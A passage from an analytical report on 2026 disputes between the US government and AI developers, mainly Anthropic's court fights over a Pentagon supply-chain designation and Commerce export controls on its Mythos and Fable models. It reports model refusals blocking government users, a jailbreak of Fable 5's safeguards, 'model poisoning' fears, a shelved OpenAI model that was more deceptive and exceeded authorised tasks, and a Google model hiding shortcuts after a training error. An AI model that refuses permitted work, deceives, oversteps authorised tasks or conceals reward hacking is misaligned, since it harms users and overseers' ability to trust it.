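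| Notice to the supplier | No advance notice under the statute | Advance notice, unless national security is urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |

Under either law, the Secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The exclusion can cover a supplier's work as a subcontractor as well as its direct sales. But neither law allows the Secretary to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the supplier, as Hegseth did on February 27. Government lawyers conceded that this part of his order had no statutory basis and did not defend it.

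Anthropic filed both cases on March 9, and the first rulings differed. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order suspending the measures before her. According to Mondaq's *The Orwell Card*, she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could be branded a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

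### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27 Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, finding no factual dispute in them that needed a trial. The First Amendment claim depended on why officials had acted.

Michael's memorandum was some of the best evidence of motive. He wrote that the risk from Anthropic had escalated during the negotiations because the company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, used the talks for publicity while behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and questioned the use of its technology during a military operation. Lin concluded that the publicity was the principal reason. Michael's list is more mixed, since it begins with the contract terms, but it is enough to show that speech was a substantial motive. The government then had to prove that the contract terms alone would have led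 to the same result.

Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without any public statement. Lin did not believe this. The Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years while praising the company, and the private negotiations had stayed respectful. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record from before the press reported the dispute. The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of its contract. If so, signing the clause would not have removed the danger, and the refusal to sign cannot fully explain the exclusion.

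At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government would violate the First Amendment if it ended a contract solely to stop public criticism of the President. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

#### Whether officials believed in the danger

Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied with detailed evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To change an installed model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it.

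The government then changed its argument. In a court declaration on March 17, Michael repeated that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updated models. By the summer, government lawyers described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that the company might corrupt a new version before delivering it. They accepted that Anthropic's technology was in itself no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The only difference was that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted Anthropic.

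Lin thought that officials' own behaviour contradicted this fear. Days before calling Anthropic a danger to national security, Hegseth had proposed using a law for products essential to national security. These positions are not strictly inconsistent, because a military can depend on a product and distrust its maker. Michael's "very close" email is harder to explain, because two days before sending it he had described the company as an unacceptable threat. Michael wrote in the email, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, that he required only one more change, to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". He later accused Anthropic of misleading the public about the negotiations, and said that Heck had attended only 20 minutes of them in four months.

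The government also continued to seek Anthropic's help. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity. The press reported that the National Security Agency had started using it.

The breadth of the measures supported the same conclusion. A fear of sabotaged weapons does not explain why the National Endowment for the Arts should stop using Claude to design its website, an example Lin gave in her March decision, or why a defence contractor should end civilian business with Anthropic. Officials also announced the punishment on social media before they had begun the formal process, which in Lin's view made sense only as an attempt to make a public example of the company.

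#### Failures of law and procedure

Lin held separately that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252. She read "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" as referring to covert attacks, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly and negotiated over them.

Officials had also skipped safeguards that apply before a designation. Hegseth had to explain to congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he sent them six identical letters that discussed none of them. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

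On the Fifth Amendment claim, Lin ruled that the government had, without due process, damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. Officials must normally give a company notice and a chance to respond first, unless there is an emergency. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai Technology, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Advance notice could have made a difference, since Anthropic could have told the Pentagon that it had no access to installed models.

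Anthropic lost on one constitutional claim, that the President had exceeded his powers, and on its claims against agencies that had taken no final action. It won on nearly everything else. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reported that Lin cancelled the designation, made the March injunction permanent and refused the government even a short delay. The Pentagon could still choose another AI supplier by lawful means.

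### The D.C. Circuit majority

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under Section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The main dispute was over the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that Congress meant interference with a bad motive. The majority disagreed, reasoning that people can manipulate a product for good reasons and that the statute covers what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the purpose. Katsas, as quoted by RedState, had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". On this reading, however, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and the judges regarded this as a "certainty" rather than a risk.

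According to a summary in the National Law Review, the majority agreed that "adversary" and "subvert" in Section 3252 suggest hostile intent, and that Lin had reasonably found none. The two rulings are therefore compatible on the statutes. Congress wrote the 2018 law more broadly, so Anthropic could win under Section 3252 and lose under the 2018 law.

The judges also thought the Pentagon had good reason to worry about relying on Claude. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. The dispute over the overseas operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas wrote that officials could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

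This differs greatly from the California case, where undisputed evidence showed that the Pentagon's usage policy was a purely contractual limit. Katsas described Anthropic as "willing and able" to enforce its contract through training. Both accounts can be accurate, because a company that cannot alter an installed model can still train the next one to refuse more. But there is little evidence that Anthropic had done this to the Pentagon. The refusals that government lawyers cited repeatedly in California happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), criticised the majority on similar grounds, noting that the government had dropped its claim about manipulation after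 deployment and that the court accepted Anthropic's role in training and its theoretical ability to supply updates as sufficient.

#### The clean break and the lack of notice

Anthropic argued that Hegseth could have taken the less intrusive step of ending its contract in the ordinary way, without branding it a threat to national security. The majority replied that an ordinary termination would have damaged the company's reputation just as much if officials had given the same reasons. The judges were also sceptical of the claimed damage because Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. They accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and expensive review of every system that used Claude.

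This reasoning is persuasive for the Pentagon's own systems, where commanders need to know in advance what their software will do. It is less persuasive on reputation, because other customers can dismiss a lost contract as a commercial disagreement over terms but find it harder to ignore a formal finding that the firm endangers the country.

The majority also held that Anthropic had received due process, because the Pentagon told it promptly about the exclusion and then let it object. Section 4713 allows officials to give notice after an exclusion in urgent national security cases, and the judges accepted that officials had a legitimate need to act quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. If Claude was safe enough to use until the autumn, giving a few weeks'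 notice would have done the Pentagon little harm.

#### Why the majority saw no retaliation

On the First Amendment, the majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion was a serious adverse action, but disagreed about what caused the exclusion. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas observed that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding. Throughout 2024 and 2025, the Pentagon never acted against the company, but included it in the $200 million award and sought more business with it. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei published his January essay, and acted only after he had finally rejected the clause.

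Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, writing that such rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official action is lawful. He noted that in the same post Hegseth also complained about how Anthropic did business and demanded "full, unrestricted access" to its models for every lawful purpose. In his view, the dispute was contractual, and the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to keep a supplier it considered a security risk.

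The two courts also placed the burden of proof on different parties. Lin had required the government to prove that it would have acted even without Anthropic's speech. The majority's test required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion, and the judges found no connection. They did not need to find that the Pentagon would have treated a silent company the same way.

The majority ended its opinion by noting that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation, while an unrestricted one might pick the wrong people to kill. It concluded that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance these dangers.

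### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, a standard way to interpret a general phrase at the end of a list. She argued that because "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" describe hostile or deceptive acts, the manipulation must be subversive or deceptive too. Anthropic had deceived nobody, because it had told the Pentagon about its restrictions.

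She objected on practical grounds that the majority had given the Pentagon a powerful bargaining tool. A contractor with a lawful restriction that the Secretary dislikes must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as MeriTalk quotes her. She did not think Congress had intended this when it passed a law against threats such as foreign sabotage.

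The National Law Review summary raises a similar concern about ordinary software. A company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bill can "deny" the government access, and one that updates its product can "manipulate" it. Many software suppliers can do both. If the majority's reading stands, the law's wording will protect few of them, and they will depend on officials choosing not to use the law against them.

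Henderson did not decide the First Amendment question because her reading of the statute was enough to resolve the case. Her dissent therefore gives Anthropic no direct support on retaliation. Across the two final rulings, three judges decided that question, and two found no retaliation.

### Whether refusal can be separated from speech

The government told Lin that "no speech or expressive conduct" was at issue, because the dispute concerned contract terms. Dorf on Law had raised a similar doubt about whether refusing a term is speech. Lin replied that contract negotiations can involve matters of great public concern, and that Anthropic was speaking when it told the Pentagon and the public why it was keeping the limits. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the company's advocacy was speech, but treated its refusal of the clause as something other than speech. Neither court held that a refusal without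 explanation is protected.

The distinction is difficult to apply to the statement of February 26, because Amodei both rejected the clause and explained publicly why he thought it dangerous. Hegseth's post the next day attacked both the company's refusal and its rhetoric. A more useful test is how Hegseth would have treated two hypothetical suppliers, one that signed the clause but kept criticising the government and another that refused it privately and said nothing in public.

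The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for two years, so the majority's timeline is good evidence that it would probably have continued to do so if the company had given way on the contract. But a finding of retaliation depends on how the Pentagon would have treated a supplier that refused the same terms without criticizing it publicly. If the Pentagon would merely have stopped buying from that supplier, then Anthropic's speech caused the rest of the punishment, even though speech alone had never provoked any. The timeline does not show that the Pentagon would have excluded Anthropic without its advocacy.

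The ultimatum of February 24 is the best evidence for the government here. Two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth said in a meeting that he would designate Anthropic unless it accepted the clause. This suggests that a supplier that refused quietly would have faced the same designation. But the press had been covering the dispute since January, and Michael's memorandum listed the company's publicity as one reason for the increased risk. There is no real case to compare, because no supplier is known to have refused the clause in private, and Hegseth said that the others had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

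The refusal also explains some of the measures much better than others. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Section 4713 exclusion, the measure closest to a purchasing decision. Lin also reviewed the President's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which went well beyond the Pentagon's own purchases and are much stronger evidence of punishment.

This difference does not fully reconcile the rulings. Lin also found the Section 3252 designation retaliatory, and its legal effect was similar to that of the exclusion the majority upheld. The same Secretary signed both on the same day, and he is unlikely to have acted from anger in one and from purely contractual concerns in the other.

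#### The government's case

The government has a reasonable argument that does not depend on Hegseth's motives. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy, but a commander who needed an exception would still have had to wait for a private company's answer. After the September ruling, Michael said soldiers would sleep better knowing that no company could "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

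Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank where he is a senior fellow. He agreed with Lin that a claim of national security cannot end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. In the D.C. Circuit, Thayer also filed the only outside brief supporting the government, while 15 outside briefs supported Anthropic.

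This is a strong argument for replacing Claude but a weaker defence of the designation, because Amodei had already offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, and doing so would have ended its uncertainty. The government answered that ordinary purchasing rules would not stop Anthropic from entering the Pentagon's systems as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this problem, and that existing rules on barred contractors appear to cover it.

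Grossi (2026), in *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight*, took the opposite view from Thayer. Grossi, who had filed a brief in the California case, argued that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech and disguised the punishment as an administrative decision. Grossi proposed that a company should first have to show suspicious timing, targeting or public statements, and that it depends on a government contract or licence. The government would then have to prove that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. In the Washington case, the Pentagon would have had to show how it would have treated a supplier that refused without speaking publicly.

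#### Claude's training as expression

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles, which *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) describes as forming Claude's character and values. The D.C. Circuit discussed this training in detail and quoted Amodei on the "identity, character, values, and personality" it is meant to produce. The majority cited the training as evidence that Anthropic manipulates its product.

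FIRE and its co-signers argued that a developer's design choices are expression. If they are right, this part of the ruling weakens the majority's view that the dispute was only about a contract, because the Pentagon would have excluded Claude partly for the values Anthropic chose to express through it. A court could accept this and still rule for the government, since a buyer has to be able to reject a product whose design doesn't suit it. The argument would be stronger against a measure that punished Anthropic for selling the same design to anyone else.

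### The rehearing petition and the appeal in California

After the two rulings, Lin's injunction still blocked the wider measures, but the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on Pentagon contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for companies that rely on Anthropic.

The scope of the exclusion is unclear. The standard contract clause bans the use of a listed product "as part of the performance of the contract", and the National Law Review summary raises the question of whether this includes accounting or personnel software that runs on Claude. Some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe. If many do, a lawful exclusion will have some of the same effect as the commercial ban that government lawyers declined to defend.

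On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Even if Anthropic wins a rehearing, the judges could decide the case on Henderson's reading of "manipulate" and leave the retaliation question open.

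In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 without asking for an emergency stay. The appeals court paused the case at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In October, after that ruling, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reported no further action in the California litigation since Lin's permanent injunction.

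## What followed when AI companies published findings about danger

While Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's exclusion in court, the Commerce Department imposed restrictions that led the company to withdraw its two newest models from every customer. This dispute concerned a danger that Anthropic had itself announced. Most of the evidence suggests that the restrictions had other causes, but the case still comes closer than the Pentagon dispute to a government punishing an AI developer for disclosing a risk.

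### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding software weaknesses to be distributed widely (Fortune, 2026). Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies so that they could repair their systems before attackers obtained similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then added about 40 American software companies after consulting US security agencies.

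The government did not punish this disclosure, although it was already fighting Anthropic in court. Officials discussed with Anthropic who should have the model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response because of the threat to the financial system. Relations between the government and the company seemed to be improving.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration worsened over foreign access to Mythos. Governments and businesses abroad wanted to use it to check their own software, and Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. The company later said it had added about 50 more. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* dates the public announcement to June 2. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to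 China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* relays a Wired report that the company was SK Telecom and that the White House had ordered Anthropic to revoke its access. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it with China, and a person close to Anthropic said Anthropic had complied quickly. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release.

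That release came on June 9, in two versions built on the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that could help a hacker (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not make the safeguards impossible to bypass. A person close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times without hearing an objection. Another told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

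### The order of June 12

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to speak to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. The government may have prompted Amazon's tests. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

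The two sides disagree about what happened on June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A person at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and described the problem only as a "national security threat". Anthropic had not withdrawn them by 5:21 p.m., when it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

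Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Violating the order could bring civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

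Freifeld, whose agency had seen the letter, reported that Lutnick gave as his reason an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain or use the models. Lutnick did not explain how they would do so, and Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department has often sent such letters to restrict semiconductor sales to China. Applying one to the use of an AI model was new, and lawyers doubted that it was legal. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions in which the department said that using cloud software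 remotely is not an export. Members of Congress had also proposed a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

The regulation that Lutnick cited as the letter's legal basis deals with military intelligence users from a specified group of countries, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country, including close allies. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order cancelled.

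### How the controls ended

Anthropic replied on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the jailbreak was narrow, that the software flaws it had revealed were minor, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

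More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with what was in it.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, defended the order. He said officials had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Business Recorder. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have issued the order if Anthropic had paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

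Talks lasted two weeks. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

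Anthropic made three commitments in return, which the law firm Spencer Fane lists in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not define either condition or promise a hearing.

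### Which explanation fits best

Amazon's finding best explains the timing. Officials had not objected to Fable's launch, by the company's account, but acted the day after Jassy's call. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls at the Commerce Department, disputed this in testimony to a House committee in July. He said the action "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments.

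This is hard to reconcile with CAISI's reported conclusion. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also tried to reproduce Amazon's results on less capable models. Several found the same flaws, and every model tested could match the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. A company's tests of its own product deserve some caution, but the outside experts largely agreed. Amazon's results gave officials a reason to ask for a repair, but they do not explain why officials needed a worldwide ban by the end of the day.

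It also doesn't readily explain the ban on Mythos 5, which trusted partners were already using with fewer safeguards. The dispute over foreign access explains the ban better. Officials who feared that Anthropic was giving a powerful hacking tool to the wrong organisations abroad had reason to choose export controls and to write about diversion to foreign militaries. The way the controls ended also fits two separate worries. Mythos returned first, to organisations the government had approved by name, while Fable returned only after Anthropic had improved its safeguards.

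Anthropic's warnings mattered less directly. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. The government might have learned how capable Mythos was from its own tests, but Anthropic had been telling the public for two months that models of this class were dangerous. In June the company had to argue that Fable could do little that rival models could not. Semafor said this argument risked ceding the moral high ground.

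Officials who believe a company's warning and act on it are not retaliating. In this case, officials also waited two months and cooperated with Anthropic in the meantime, which does little to suggest that they wanted to punish the company for its warning. But a developer that expects officials to use its warnings as the standard for restricting its products has a reason to describe those products more cautiously.

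#### The earlier quarrel

Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that two days after the order, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon had removed Anthropic "forever" and that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". But Hegseth did not issue the export controls, and his satisfaction is weak evidence about Lutnick's motives.

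The way officials imposed the order is better evidence of hostility. They gave Anthropic very little time, restricted far more people than the stated danger required, and did not consult the other departments that normally review export licences, though Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not require that consultation. Jassy had warned about every leading developer, but only Anthropic received an order. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the motive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

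OpenAI's treatment favours the second of Ball's explanations. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners because of its advanced capabilities. OpenAI was not in a public fight with the administration, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump at a G7 meeting that month. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

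The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received an order, backed by penalties, after customers had begun using its product. OpenAI also knew by then what might happen to a developer that refused. Officials were evidently willing to restrict a company they were on good terms with, but they may still have been quicker to coerce one they disliked.

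The most likely explanation is that officials were already alarmed about foreign access, took Amazon's report as confirmation, and lost patience when Anthropic defended its safeguards instead of withdrawing the models. The Pentagon dispute may have made them less patient. In this case, no public document lists the company's publicity among the reasons for acting, as Michael's memorandum did. On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for some of the evidence that would help settle the matter. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had evaluated them all against the same standard.

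Amazon told Anthropic about the weakness, then reported it to the government, and Anthropic lost its products. Analysts questioned Amazon's motive because it sells rival models as well as Anthropic's. Other developers may respond by becoming more careful about whom they let test their models. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could also discourage AI companies from being open with the government.

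### Disclosures with milder consequences or none

Other AI companies disclosed dangers in 2026 without facing anything like the June order.

| Disclosure | Who received it | Known government response | Timing | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability of Mythos Preview, April | Security agencies and the public | Cooperation over who should have access | Following weeks | Not applicable |
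| Weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, June | Anthropic, then the White House | Export controls on Anthropic | One day after Jassy's call | Diversion to foreign military intelligence |
| Capabilities of GPT-5.6, June | The government | Request for a limited release | Before launch | Advanced capabilities |
| Poor alignment results for GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The public, through the press | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
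| Training mistake at Google, October | The public | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Weaknesses in cryptography, December | The government, then the public | Reported request to suspend research | Before the public statement | None published |

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

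In October Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which described an error during a training run. Google had meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally also applied the penalty to its written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These two cases are weak evidence that the government tolerates bad news. OpenAI had already withheld its model, so officials had nothing on the market to restrict. Google described a training mistake, which gave agencies no obvious reason to act against a product. The April warning about Mythos is a better test because it concerned a severe danger and came from a company already in conflict with the government. That warning still led to cooperation at first.

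#### The cryptography findings

The December disclosure involved a more serious danger. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published by OpenAI, they said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had reported the weaknesses to the government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

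The government's public response was calm. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to the newer standards faster. The next day, officials met Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies to discuss an AI safety agreement, and repeated their assessment that the discoveries did not "present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

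Officials may have gone further in private. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The agency reportedly wanted any further work kept to small teams in close contact with it, according to Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026). Freedom Bunker also cites an Axios report that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the results.

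This request makes the case a less convincing example of disclosure without consequences. It came before the public statement, so it was not retaliation for it, and it was apparently meant to contain a dangerous discovery. But the companies would have avoided the request, at least for a time, if they had told the government nothing. Having to stop research could also make them lose money and the chance to find further weaknesses.

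Companies may find such a request difficult to refuse. In July, Kessler had told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for new releases. Anthropic and OpenAI still publicly defended their research, citing cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. AFP took their statement as a sign that the tests were continuing, but it was writing only a day later, too soon to tell whether the government would object.

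### Hostile remarks and a private lawsuit

Officials' insults don't reliably predict what the government will do. In October 2025 Sacks, then the administration's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending public rules to suit a private interest, and Sacks was attacking the company's support for federal and state AI laws. The formal measures against Anthropic began four months later, after it refused the Pentagon's contract clause. During the export-control dispute, Sacks was more conciliatory, writing that the administration valued Anthropic's technical capabilities and that the problem "should be easily resolved".

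If Anthropic lost customers or investors because of the October denunciation, the loss is hard to see. As of mid-June 2026, it had recently raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation. The export controls, by contrast, took its best models off the market while it was preparing to go public.

Companies that speak publicly about danger can also face costly private lawsuits. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that developers could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

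No official brought the suit, so it is not regulatory retaliation, but it could have a similar effect on speech. If courts treat public agreement about a danger as evidence of an illegal agreement, executives will have a reason to avoid endorsing one another's warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI, both defendants, still issued their joint statement on cryptography less than three months later. But that statement was about a specific technical discovery, which is easier to defend than a shared call for developers to slow down.

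### What the cases leave out

There are very few cases, and Anthropic was the target in most of the harsh ones. It published unusually strong warnings, refused the Pentagon's terms, campaigned for regulation and released a model with exceptional hacking abilities, any of which might have provoked officials. No other developer did all four, so comparing companies cannot show which of them mattered.

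The cases without a known sanction are also less certain than they look, because the government can act in private. It did not publicise the June 12 letter, which Axios first reported. In September the advocacy group Protect Democracy was suing for information about the framework the White House could use to review advanced models, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published the framework in mid-October. According to the Axios report that Freedom Bunker relays, the administration had also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models in what resembled "a secret regulatory regime". If that is right, some developers with no known sanction may have been sanctioned privately.

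Nobody has counted the findings that companies decided not to publish. Even a long run of unpunished disclosures could therefore mean either that officials tolerate bad news or that companies publish only what they expect officials to accept.

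## Earlier cases of firms that refused or defied a government

Some older disputes between firms and governments had simpler causes than Anthropic's. In the last three cases in the table, the government objected to something the firm had said or done, and the firm had not refused any request.

| Case | What the firm refused or did | In public? | What followed | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
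| Qwest, 2001 | Refused a request from the NSA | No | A contract went to other companies | Weak: the chief executive's own account |
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Refused surveillance orders | No, the case was secret | Threat of daily fines, then compliance | Clear: to compel obedience |
| Lavabit, 2013 | Refused to hand over encryption keys | Only after it closed | Fine of $5,000 a day | Clear: to compel obedience |
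| Apple, 2016 | Refused to help unlock an iPhone | Yes | The FBI dropped the case | Good: access and a legal precedent |
| Google, 2018 | Declined to renew a Pentagon AI contract | Yes | Some hostile remarks, then more contracts | No sign of punishment |
| Apple, 2025 | Resisted a British order on encrypted backups | Partly, since the law required secrecy | Litigation and a narrower second order | Fairly clear: access |
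| Ant Group, 2020 | Its founder criticised regulators | Yes | Regulators halted its share listing | Fairly strong, but the risks were real |
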